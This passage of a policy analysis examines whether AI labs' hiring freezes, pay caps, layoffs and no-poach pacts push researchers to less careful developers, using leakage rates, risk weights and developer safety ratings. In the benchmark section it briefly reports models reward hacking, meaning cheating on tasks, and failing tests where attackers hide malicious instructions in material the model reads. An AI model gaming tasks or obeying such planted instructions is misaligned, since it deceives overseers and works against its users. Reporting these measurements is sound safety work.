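Other people stayed in Michigan but left their field. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals in the state became more likely to change industry after 1985, compared with similar workers elsewhere, and that those who did earned less, which suggests that their skills were less valuable in their new jobs. This resembles a researcher leaving AI for another kind of work, which lowers leakage.

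None of these figures is a leakage rate. Calculating one would require the total number of people whom non-competes stopped from joining another Michigan employer, as well as the number who left for another state. Unlike a hiring freeze, which restricts a company, the law restricted employees, so Michigan is a better guide to rules that limit where existing staff can go, including no-poach pacts, than to a freeze. Some skilled people moved a long way to escape the Michigan rule, but most did not.

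### What the cases imply for AI researchers

The table compares the cases. Only the carbon forecasts and the banking study give leakage rates in roughly the sense used for AI labour.

| Restriction | Who could escape it | Measured displacement | Closeness to AI hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon prices and limits, in models | Producers and fuel users outside the policy | Typically 5–25% of the cut in emissions in one review; means of 14% and 27% in the two reviews | Low: goods and fuel move, not skilled people |
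| Emissions trading, as observed | Power plants in nearby states; companies that could invest elsewhere | No clear change in international trade; more investment outside the schemes; no overall rate | Low, though the industries that moved most easily resemble AI labs in some ways |
| Higher capital requirements for British banks | Foreign banks' branches in Britain | About one-third of the effect on lending | Moderate: competitors in the same market expanded, but loans are not people |
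| Cap on H-1B visas | Multinationals with foreign offices | 0.42 jobs abroad per unfilled position; 0.93 at the most international companies | Moderate: the cap restricted skilled hiring, but the jobs stayed with the same employer |
| Enforceable non-competes in Michigan | Inventors willing to move to another state | Moves rose from 0.24% to 0.32% of patents, while falling from 0.20% to 0.13% in comparison states | Moderate: researchers changed employers, but the law restricted workers, not hiring |

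The rates run from about 5% to 93%, which is hardly narrower than the range the formula gives, but some fit AI labour much better than others. One way to judge the fit is to work backwards through the formula from each rate to what it would imply about researchers.

Displacement of AI researchers is unlikely to be as low as the 14% average for carbon leakage. If a hiring restraint covered half the field, displacement that low would require the number of people willing to do frontier research to respond to pay about three times as strongly as outside developers' hiring does. The estimates for inventors suggest a response closer to a seventh as strong, if a 1% fall in pay leads outside developers to hire 1% more people. Carbon leakage is low partly because consumers can use less energy and firms can change how they produce. AI researchers have fewer good alternatives to working in their field.

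A rate of one-third, as in British banking, requires less extreme assumptions. At 50% coverage, it would mean that researchers' willingness to work in the field and outside developers' hiring respond equally to pay. The two could respond equally if a shortage of chips kept those developers from hiring many more people, or if many researchers cared more about a particular lab's mission than about staying in the field.

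The visa study makes higher rates believable too, since the most international companies replaced nearly every skilled worker they could not hire at home. Rival AI labs would have different reasons for expanding, but many already have the offices, managers and money needed to do so. A leakage rate between one-third and nine-tenths therefore seems plausible over the first year or two of a restraint covering about half the field. This range is a judgement based on the inventor estimates and the analogies, not a statistical confidence interval.

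If one lab restrained hiring alone, the rate would probably be in the upper part of that range, because almost every competitor could still recruit. An agreement covering nearly all frontier labs could bring the rate below one-third, as wider coverage does in the carbon models. The rate would also depend on the researchers' nationality and seniority, and on how many vacancies rivals had when the restraint began.

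Using the figure from the most similar case would hide these differences. The British banks had rivals in the same city that could lend to the same customers, and the multinationals already had offices abroad when the visa cap was lowered. A San Francisco lab that froze hiring during a chip shortage might lose few recruits to rivals, but it might lose most of them if it froze hiring a year later, after several competitors had opened new data centres.

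## When displacement outweighs the benefit of restraint

At a leakage rate of 60%, a hiring freeze keeps 40% of its benefit only if a researcher adds the same amount of risk at every developer. If the outside developers are careless enough, a freeze can make AI more dangerous overall, even though fewer people work on it.

A developer's risk weight is the risk that one more researcher adds there, divided by the risk that one more researcher adds at the restrained lab. If the weight is 2, an extra researcher adds twice as much risk at that developer as at the restrained lab. Nobody has measured a risk weight for any AI developer, so the weights in the examples below are assumptions.

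### The break-even leakage rate

Suppose a restrained lab gives up 100 researchers, each of whom would have added one unit of risk there. The restraint avoids 100 units. If the leakage rate is L, outside developers gain 100 × L researchers. If those developers all have the same risk weight, w, the new researchers add 100 × L × w units. Total risk falls only if L × w is less than 1, which means:

L < 1/w

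The break-even leakage rate is 1/w, which is 50% for a weight of 2 and 25% for a weight of 4. If outside developers are exactly as risky as the restrained lab, the weight is 1, and restraint helps at any leakage rate below 100%, as with carbon emissions.

The table uses the same inequality to show how risky outside developers can be before restraint backfires. The leakage rates come from the supply-and-demand formula, using either the supply elasticity for inventors (0.14) or a more optimistic value (0.5).

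| Coverage | Highest tolerable risk weight, elasticity 0.14 | Highest tolerable risk weight, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (one lab alone) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 11 |

If AI researchers are as reluctant to leave their field as inventors are, a lab that restrains hiring on its own does more harm than good once its rivals are more than about 1.2 times as risky as it is. An agreement covering 95% of researchers could still do more good than harm with outside developers almost four times as risky as its members. However, the few developers who refuse to join may be the ones who care least about safety, so the relative risk of those outside the agreement could rise as coverage grows.

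### Adding up several destinations

Displaced researchers will go to different kinds of employers. The total displaced risk is each destination's share of these researchers multiplied by its risk weight, summed over all destinations. The shares should include only outside developers' net gains.

For example, suppose that of every 100 people a lab does not hire, 50 go to developers with a weight of 2, 10 go to developers with a weight of 4, and 40 leave the field. The first group adds 100 units of risk and the second adds 40, so the displaced risk is 140 units, but restraint avoids only 100. The average weight of the 60 displaced researchers is 2.33, so the break-even leakage rate is 43%, below the 60% rate in this example.

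If the second group's employers have so few chips that each newcomer does only 40% as much research, that group adds 16 units instead of 40. The total is then 116, and the restraint still backfires. The first group's 100 units would cancel the entire benefit even if the second group did no research. The weight of the most common destination can therefore matter more than that of the most careless one. If the first group's weight were 1.5 instead of 2, the total would be 91 and the restraint would reduce risk.

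In this example, people who leave the field neither add nor remove risk, but some could lower it by doing independent safety research. If 20 of the 40 did so and each removed half a unit of risk, the total would fall by another 10 units.

Risk weights also depend on the restrained lab's behaviour. If better testing halves the lab's risk per researcher and its rivals don't change, every rival's weight doubles. A weight of 2 becomes 4, and the break-even leakage rate falls from 50% to 25%. So a more careful lab can achieve less by restraining its hiring. If adding a researcher to the lab would reduce total risk, restraint does harm even with no leakage, and a risk weight no longer makes sense.

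Adding units together also assumes that risk grows steadily with each researcher. If most of the danger comes from whichever developer first reaches a certain capability, one more researcher may add a lot of risk at a close competitor but almost none at a developer far behind the leaders.

### How careful each developer is

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad rating of developers' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

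| Developer | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

"Safety frameworks" covers companies' published rules for managing severe risks, and "existential safety" covers their plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

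The order of the scores is more useful than their size. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but that does not mean a researcher adds eight times as much risk at Mistral. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, the three large rivals known to take or keep many of the people Anthropic might otherwise hire, rank directly below it. If the ranking is roughly right, most researchers displaced from Anthropic would go to the next most careful developers. The main exception is in Europe, where Mistral has been gaining researchers.

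The overall scores may overstate the gap between the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grade for existential safety, and reviewers found no explicit strategy for it at either company or at Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute also reports a complaint of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than others even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. On that view, the three leaders' risk weights are all close to 1, and a researcher's move from one to another changes little.

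There are good reasons to doubt the ratings. They rely mainly on public information, so a company that keeps quiet about good safety work can look the same as one that does none. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves, and it acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and answering counts towards the score. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and controllable, but a company could disagree with that policy and still be careful.

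Tests of the models themselves give somewhat different results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks, whose questions the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score instead of completing a task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

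Google DeepMind did much better on a different test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. Its Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model, failing 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Results also differ among models from the same company. Gray Swan reports a reward-hacking rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's risk weight would therefore be low on one measure and high on another, and OpenAI's could even be below 1 on reward hacking.

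These tests don't rely on what companies publish about themselves, but they cover a narrower subject. A low rate of cheating on set tasks is weak evidence that a model's developer would delay a dangerous successor or protect it from theft. iAfrica notes that Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker rates. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

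Ranking developers by openness gives yet another order. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes a transparency index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the criteria changed. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The index measures only what companies disclose, so it is a poor guide to risk weights, though outsiders need disclosure to judge anything else about the companies.

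xAI does badly in all three, and Mistral and DeepSeek do badly in the Future of Life Institute's ratings. It is reasonable to give these companies higher risk weights than Anthropic. The evidence does not support a precise number for any of them, or a confident ranking of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Whether chips limit what a new researcher adds

How much a shortage of chips lowers a developer's risk weight depends on how well people and computing power substitute for each other.

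Suppose research output depends equally on people and chips, so that doubling both doubles output, while doubling only one raises it by about 41%. An additional researcher's contribution is then proportional to the square root of the number of chips per researcher. If a developer has 16% as many chips per researcher as the restrained lab, a newcomer there contributes 40% as much, as in the second version of the example. If people and chips were perfect substitutes, the newcomer would contribute the same amount at either developer. If research required them in fixed proportions, a developer with no spare chips would gain nothing from the newcomer.

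Direct evidence on how easily labs can replace research labour with computing power is scarce and contradictory. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that the two are close substitutes. Their second model accounted for the growing computing power needed to run experiments on the most advanced AI systems as those systems grow, and it suggested that labs need both together. With only four companies in the data, it is hard to tell which model is right.

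Whether chips can replace researchers matters for the restrained lab as well as its rivals. If they can, the lab could spend the salaries it saves on more chips and hardly slow down. Its restraint would then avoid little risk, but rivals would still gain researchers. If research needs both, the freeze slows the lab more, and researchers add less at startups or Chinese developers with few advanced chips. Needing both would limit researchers less at OpenAI, Google or Meta, which have far more computing power. Even there, Noam Shazeer's complaint about his team's allocation suggests that individual teams can run short.

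### How AI's share of research changes the value of one person

AI systems that do research can make each human researcher either less or more important. Suppose AI does three-quarters of a lab's research and could take over the rest equally well. If the lab cuts its human researchers by 10%, output falls by 2.5%. But if AI agents need people to choose research questions and check results, the lab may have to leave a tenth of its agents idle too, and output could fall by 10%.

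METR's findings about Anthropic's speed-up don't show how the lab would manage with fewer researchers. The second possibility seems more realistic for now, because leading companies still compete fiercely for experienced people. They would have less reason to do so if AI could replace those people cheaply.

If AI makes researchers equally more productive everywhere, the risk weights stay the same but the amounts of risk grow. In the original example, doubling everyone's output would increase the avoided risk from 100 units to 200 and the displaced risk from 140 to 280, so the net harm would rise from 40 to 80. If the restrained lab has better AI tools than its rivals, a researcher who goes elsewhere will be less productive and the rivals' weights will fall.

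Automated research can also create danger inside a company before the company releases anything. The Future of Life Institute found that companies pay too little attention to the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and xAI had published no test data on its models' ability to do AI research. A researcher who directs hundreds of agents at a company with poor internal controls could therefore add much more risk than the company's public products suggest.

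### What people bring with them

If a researcher leaves the restrained lab and brings a technique that makes a rival's team of 200 people 1% more productive, the rival gains the equivalent of two researchers, or three including the new hire's own work. If the rival has a risk weight of 2, this adds six units of risk, compared with two for a newcomer without such knowledge.

When a researcher stays at a rival because the restrained lab has no vacancy, the restrained lab goes without what that person would have contributed. This limits the lab's capabilities, which is part of the purpose of restraint, but it may also deprive the lab of useful safety methods.

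Researchers can also bring good safety habits with them. Suppose ten researchers join a developer that has 1,000 researchers and a risk weight of 2. They add 20 units of risk. If they persuade the company to adopt a practice that makes all its research 1% less dangerous, they remove about the same amount. Such a small influence seems achievable, and employees have already helped change OpenAI's position on regulation.

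Newcomers can influence a developer only if its managers will listen, so careful researchers may have the least influence at the developers that most need them. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies, and even good policies did not always protect people. Reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic and for other efforts to suppress dissent.

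A hiring freeze would spread few of a lab's habits, since the people it turns away have never worked there. A pay cap that drives out existing staff would spread both habits and technical knowledge. Nobody knows whether the habits or the knowledge would have the larger effect on risk.

### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight developer can have a high risk weight because flaws in its models last longer. Suppose a closed model and an open model have the same flaw, which causes the same harm each month in either one. If the closed model's developer withdraws it after a month while copies of the open model stay in use for a year, the open model causes twelve times as much harm.

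Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards on average. iAfrica reports that they were generally easier to manipulate in Gray Swan's tests. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the worst at resisting hidden instructions, failing 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its safeguards by training it further.

Open weights help outside researchers study a model and find faults, but the danger grows with capability more clearly than these benefits do. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that open-weight models are helping China close its capability gap with the United States. An open-weight developer's risk weight should therefore be modest while its models are well behind the frontier, and rise as they catch up.

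### "Someone less careful will do it"

People who want careful labs to keep building advanced AI often argue that if these labs hold back, someone less careful will do the work. Applied to hiring, this argument holds only if rivals make up for most of the missing research, they are substantially more dangerous, and their progress does more harm than the careful lab's delay prevents. It also requires that few rivals respond by holding back too.

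Anthropic has used this reasoning to explain a major change in its rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set levels of AI capability and listed the safeguards the company would need before going further. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed Anthropic to pause under certain conditions. In February 2026, the company adopted a new version that separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

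Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for this. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which weakened the case for other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers.

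Anthropic warned in the policy that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out research on safety. Anthropic kept this passage in a later version and added that it could not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

AI researcher Nora Belrose made a related argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She wrote that a realistic government pause would not cover every country, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for labs elsewhere, perhaps remotely. She also expected safety research to suffer, because researchers learn how to control advanced models partly by working with them.

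Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued instead for considering a slowdown in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought people too readily treated AI progress as unstoppable, and listed valuable technologies that societies had delayed or avoided, including human cloning. She also questioned whether developers were in a race worth winning, since being first to build a system that destroys everyone brings no advantage.

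#### Would rivals replace the missing research?

When one lab acts alone, the evidence from inventors and other restrictions supports Belrose's concern more than Grace's optimism, since leakage would probably be high. But even 80% leakage would leave a fifth of the research undone, while the displacement argument often assumes that rivals would replace all of it. Grace's examples are more relevant to broad agreements. Laws and scientific norms against human cloning cover much of the world, so a researcher who wants to do it can't simply move to a nearby lab.

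Belrose expected the least careful researchers to be the first to leave if some countries paused AI development. No study appears to have tested whether the same happens under a hiring freeze. If it does, the researchers who leave may add more risk at a rival than an average newcomer would, but the lab they left would also become more careful on average.

#### Would the work go to much more dangerous developers?

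This part of the argument is weaker for a freeze at Anthropic, because the companies that compete most closely with it for researchers also have the safety ratings closest to its own. Most of the lowest-scoring developers are not at the frontier of capability. The Future of Life Institute notes, for example, that DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable in April 2026. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic restrained hiring together, because more of the remaining demand for researchers would come from Meta, xAI and Chinese companies.

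If leakage is high, unilateral restraint can do harm even when the restrained lab is only slightly more careful than its competitors. At a leakage rate of 80%, restraint does harm once the average risk weight exceeds 1.25. Someone who believes that Anthropic is only slightly more careful than OpenAI can therefore reasonably oppose a freeze at Anthropic alone, although the same freeze should help a little if the leading labs are equally dangerous.

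#### Does it matter who is ahead?

Anthropic's argument depends on the assumption that a careful lab uses its position near the front to make AI safer. Belrose's point about learning from advanced models supports that assumption, as does Anthropic's record of publishing safety research. But a hiring freeze is much milder than a pause because the lab keeps its existing staff and models. It can continue its safety research, though it may fall behind over time.

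A lab's lead may last only months, in which case the lab loses less by slowing down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against giving up safety regulation to win a national race, because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

The same speed also helps a careless developer overtake a lab that slows down for a year. Abiri writes about national rules, which can bind every developer in a country, so his conclusion supports joint restraint more than a freeze by one company. Rapid spread also affects risk weights, because if a discovery reaches every developer within months, it matters less which one employs the person who made it.

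#### Would anyone follow?

Rivals have sometimes copied Anthropic's safety rules. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first safety policy. If a hiring limit also persuaded a large competitor to limit its own hiring, the benefit could easily exceed the initial displacement. But the companies gave up little at first by adopting those policies, whereas a company that limits hiring gives up researchers immediately.

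One lab's retreat from its safety commitments can also spread to others. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, sometimes citing what competitors might do. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The findings don't show that the others copied Anthropic, but they show how widely companies now use competition as an excuse. thezvi also objects, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the new version replaces firm commitments with the company's judgement of whether a release's benefits exceed its risks.

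Almost any developer can claim that another is less careful. Anthropic can point to OpenAI, OpenAI to Meta, and Meta to DeepSeek. Each claim might be true, and each company might be right that holding back alone would achieve little, but all of them could be safer if they held back together. So although displacement is a good reason to reject some unilateral restraints, it is a poor reason to reject an agreement that covers most of the field. The companies' public support for slowing down also depends on what others do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several large developers in different countries stop at the same time, and neither has offered to go first.

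### Whether careful labs speed up the race

Some critics within the AI safety movement think the usual argument is backwards, because careful labs speed up the race by hiring so many talented people. They argue that OpenAI's large models pushed Google and others to compete, and that Anthropic then became another competitor to keep up with. Its reputation for safety may also attract researchers who would never have worked on advanced AI for a less careful company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made a similar criticism, describing both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself.

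If the critics are right, restraint avoids more risk than the basic calculation includes. In the example with 140 units of displaced risk, suppose rivals would have responded to the lab's 100 new researchers by adding 20 of their own, at a risk weight of 2. Not hiring the 100 then avoids another 40 units, which brings the total avoided risk to 140, equal to the displaced risk.

Competition works against this, because rivals that win a slower lab's customers and investors can hire more people. Which effect is larger depends on whether those rivals expand mainly because they feel threatened or because they can afford to. Anthropic and OpenAI both grew very quickly in 2025, but that fits either explanation, because they shared a booming market and many potential investors.

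## Hiring freezes, pay caps and no-poach pacts

Freezes, layoffs and pay caps can displace very different people, even when they reduce a lab's research staff by the same number. A no-poach pact may not reduce total hiring. Only one or a few labs adopt each of these restraints, so researchers can still find work at other large developers.

### Freezes and headcount caps

A freeze is stricter than a headcount cap because the lab can't replace people who leave. How much stricter depends on turnover, and published estimates differ widely. Zeki Data reports 22 hires per departure at Anthropic in 2025. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, which summarises SignalFire's mid-2025 research, gives 2.68 for engineers. The table shows how much a cap would reduce hiring if each company could hire only to replace people who left.

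| Company | Cut in hiring, SignalFire's ratios | Cut in hiring, Zeki's ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | 95% |
| OpenAI | 54% | 82% |
| Meta | 52% | 67% |
| Google | 15% | about 50% (DeepMind only, 2026) |

Under either set of figures, a cap would turn away the largest share of recruits at Anthropic and the smallest at Google. At Google, a freeze could turn away two to seven times as many people as a cap.

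Many of these people already have jobs. SignalFire (2025) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the payments company Stripe as the main sources of AI labs' staff. It also found that new graduates made up only 7% of hires at the 15 largest technology companies. If Anthropic's freeze kept an engineer at Stripe, no frontier developer would gain anyone, whereas if it kept a researcher at Google, a rival would have one more researcher than it otherwise would. Leakage should therefore be lower for a lab that recruits mostly from other technology companies than for one that recruits mostly from its rivals.

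A freeze on all jobs would affect many people besides researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic had more than 500 open roles, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). About 90 were in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. Some advertisements may cover several posts, but research was evidently a small part of Anthropic's recruitment. A company-wide freeze would also limit sales, which could help rivals win customers and hire more researchers. A freeze on research jobs alone would avoid most of these effects.

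### Layoffs

A lab could shrink quickly by laying off researchers, but this would probably displace more research per person than a hiring freeze, because those who left would take the lab's know-how with them.

Suppose a freeze turns away 100 candidates, the leakage rate is 60%, and the outside developers have a risk weight of 1.5. The restrained lab avoids 100 units of risk and the outside developers add 90, so the freeze reduces total risk slightly. Suppose instead that the lab lays off 100 equally productive researchers. Again, 60% join outside developers, but what each teaches their new colleagues is worth another quarter of a researcher. The outside developers now add 112.5 units, so the layoffs increase total risk. The know-how the lab loses doesn't lower its own risk to match, because the remaining staff still have most of it.

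No study appears to have measured how much know-how spreads through AI layoffs, but research on non-compete agreements offers indirect evidence. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) used changes in American state laws to show that making these agreements easier to enforce reduced innovation. ProMarket's summary of the research attributes the decline to sharp drops in inventors' moves and in the spread of knowledge, especially in young, fast-growing sectors. This suggests that a sudden wave of moves should spread more knowledge.

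Layoffs also put many people on the market at once. A candidate turned away by a hiring freeze can often stay in their current job, but someone who has been laid off needs a new one soon, particularly if their visa depends on it. Recruiters know this, and one Beijing headhunter flew to California after Meta announced its 2026 layoffs.

Layoffs would send fewer researchers to rival labs if managers dismissed the people rivals were least likely to want. Companies that cut staff to save money often try to do this. But a lab that cut staff to slow its progress would have to dismiss people who contributed to that progress, and rivals would want to hire them.

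### Pay caps

A pay cap affects people unequally, because only some of them can earn more elsewhere. Suppose a lab caps pay at $1 million a year, and one of its researchers values its mission enough to give up $500,000 a year to work there. She will stay unless a rival offers more than $1.5 million. A colleague who cares just as much but has an offer of $3 million will leave, and so will someone who doesn't care about the mission and has an offer of $1.2 million.

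Under a pay cap, the first people to leave are those whose outside offers exceed the cap by more than they value staying. Most of them will be experienced and in demand, and nearly all will already have another job lined up. Even if few people leave, they may include the researchers who would help a rival most. If the cap applies only to new recruits, the lab keeps its trained staff but still loses the candidates with the best alternatives.

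Most workers don't resign when other employers pay more. Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* reports that between 10% and 20% of workers quit when one employer cuts wages, although in a perfectly competitive market virtually all would. Changing jobs takes effort, and people grow attached to their colleagues and where they live. But some AI researchers receive offers several times their current pay, which few other workers do.

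#### Anthropic's refusal to match Meta's offers

The closest thing to a test of a pay cap at a safety-minded lab came in 2025, when Meta offered some researchers at rival companies signing bonuses of $100 million and Anthropic did not raise individual employees' pay in response. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained on a podcast that the company assigns each recruit to a level and does not negotiate it. He thought it unfair for one person to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had picked that person (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). The policy limited pay for the sake of fairness and company culture, not to slow AI development.

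Amodei said, without giving numbers, that many employees had turned Meta down and that Meta had recruited far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies. At least seven people had left OpenAI for Meta by then. Amodei also argued that Meta was recruiting the people who cared least about a mission. If he was right, a pay cap would leave a careful lab with a more committed staff but send less committed people to developers that may already take less care.

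Anthropic's retention at the time seems to support the idea that mission can make up for pay. SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's rate was lower than Anthropic's even though it sometimes paid heavily to keep people. According to Nolan, it offered some staff bonuses of more than $2 million and shares worth $20 million or more to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. But OpenAI may have made these offers because it was already losing people, so the comparison does not show that high pay fails to keep staff.

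The retention figures also can't show how Anthropic's staff responded to Meta's offers, because SignalFire published them on 20 May 2025, before reports of the $100 million bonuses appeared in June. They come from what people wrote on LinkedIn and cover employees in general. Meta's figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn has no separate profile for its AI division.

Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD had, like Anthropic, said they would not match poaching offers. It found that Meta's offers had succeeded in many cases, though some researchers turned them down. Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines refused a Meta offer reported to be worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure Meta disputed. He later joined Meta, so an early refusal is not good evidence that someone will stay.

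The biggest difficulty is that Anthropic's staff owned shares that were rising fast in value. OODA Loop put the company's value at $170 billion in August 2025. A year later, Fore reported that Anthropic was aiming to go public at a $2 trillion valuation, nearly 12 times as much. Leaving aside the effect of new shares, a stake worth $8.5 million in 2025 would have been worth $100 million at that price. An employee who turned Meta down could have done so for the mission, the shares, or both. A pay cap strict enough to slow a lab would have to limit shares as well as salaries, and Anthropic has not tried that.

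Anthropic appears to have kept its policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that candidates still could not negotiate their pay. Advertised base salaries for staff software engineers were $320,000 to $405,000, which is high by most standards. At least some interviewers asked candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Two former employees said the question was new, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that interviewers were already asking it in 2025.

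The interview question is close to asking candidates whether they would stay under a strict pay cap. One candidate wrote on Blind that he admitted he would be unhappy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Others may rehearse a better answer, since some applicants pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Amodei's doubts about why newer employees join suggest that the company's mission may keep fewer people from leaving now than it did in 2025. No published figures show how many newer employees would leave if their pay fell.

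Anthropic's experience in 2025 suggests that a careful lab can refuse to bid for individual employees without an obvious exodus, as long as its normal pay is high and its shares are rising in value. This is a single case, however, and the restriction was much milder than a pay cap.

### No-poach pacts

Labs in a no-poach pact can still fill vacancies from outside it, so the pact may do little to slow AI development. But a researcher determined to leave one member lab can no longer join another, and so may go to a less careful developer.

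In Zeki's data, 39 of every 100 people who left Google DeepMind joined Anthropic or OpenAI. A pact among the three companies not to recruit from each other would have blocked those moves. If all 39 had still left, and had chosen among the remaining destinations in the same proportions as the other leavers, Meta would have received 34 of every 100 instead of 21, and other destinations 66 instead of 40. If all 39 had stayed at DeepMind, neither Meta nor any other employer outside the pact would have gained directly. The displacement a pact causes therefore depends on how many of the people it blocks stay with their current employer.

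The best evidence comes from Silicon Valley, where Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar belonged to secret no-poach pacts between at least 2005 and 2009. Their managers told recruiters which companies' employees they could not approach, and some recruiting departments kept written lists. Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, describes how a company that noticed a violation would contact a senior manager at the other company, who then stopped it. In one case, Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Eric Schmidt of Google, who replied that the recruiter responsible would be fired within the hour.

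Conversable Economist's *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* (2025) summarises research by Eric Posner and Ruth Zheng, who trace Silicon Valley's no-poach pacts to an understanding between Lucasfilm and Pixar in the 1980s. The two companies agreed not to cold-call each other's staff, to notify each other before making an offer to someone who had applied, and not to bid against each other. More than 40 companies eventually took part in similar pacts. Many newcomers joined, although economists often expect new competitors to undermine such agreements.

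#### The effect on pay

The US Department of Justice began investigating in 2009 and forced the companies to end the pacts. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) uses salaries that employees reported to Glassdoor to compare the eight companies with other technology firms, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, before and after the pacts ended. Because the companies did not choose when the pacts ended, Gibson could use this comparison to estimate the pacts' effect on pay. He estimates that they reduced salaries at the colluding companies by 5.6% on average, a gap that had closed by 2012. The 2021 brief also found that stock bonuses were about 40% lower during the pacts, though the data on bonuses were much less complete.

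The fall in pay could itself displace researchers, since a lab that pays less will attract fewer people from outside the pact. Outside developers may also benefit by being able to hire at lower pay. *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2019), a preliminary draft of the same research, models two colluding firms and an outsider that pays more than either. When the pact lowered pay at the colluding firms, it also lowered pay at the outsider, which faced less competition for its staff.

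Gibson's estimates and Lucasfilm and Pixar's agreement to avoid bidding wars are evidence that the pacts mattered. Some people doubt that they mattered much. The Technology Policy Institute's *Antitrust and High-Tech* argues that the pacts prohibited only cold calls, and that the companies could still hire anyone who showed interest in moving.

#### Where people went

Gibson's 2019 draft also tracked where people worked next, using Glassdoor users who reported their salaries more than once. While the pacts were in force, employees of the colluding companies were 6.8 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer. They were 6.4 points less likely to join another colluding company, and about as likely as before to join an outside one. So most of the people who could not move within the pact seem to have stayed put rather than leaving for an outside company.

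These are the only known direct estimates of displacement under a no-poach pact, and they are weak. They come from an incomplete draft and are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase in moves to outside companies. They also cover technology workers in general, few of whom had offers like those AI researchers receive today. If Meta offered an employee of a pact member ten times their salary, that employee would be less likely to stay than a typical engineer was in 2008.

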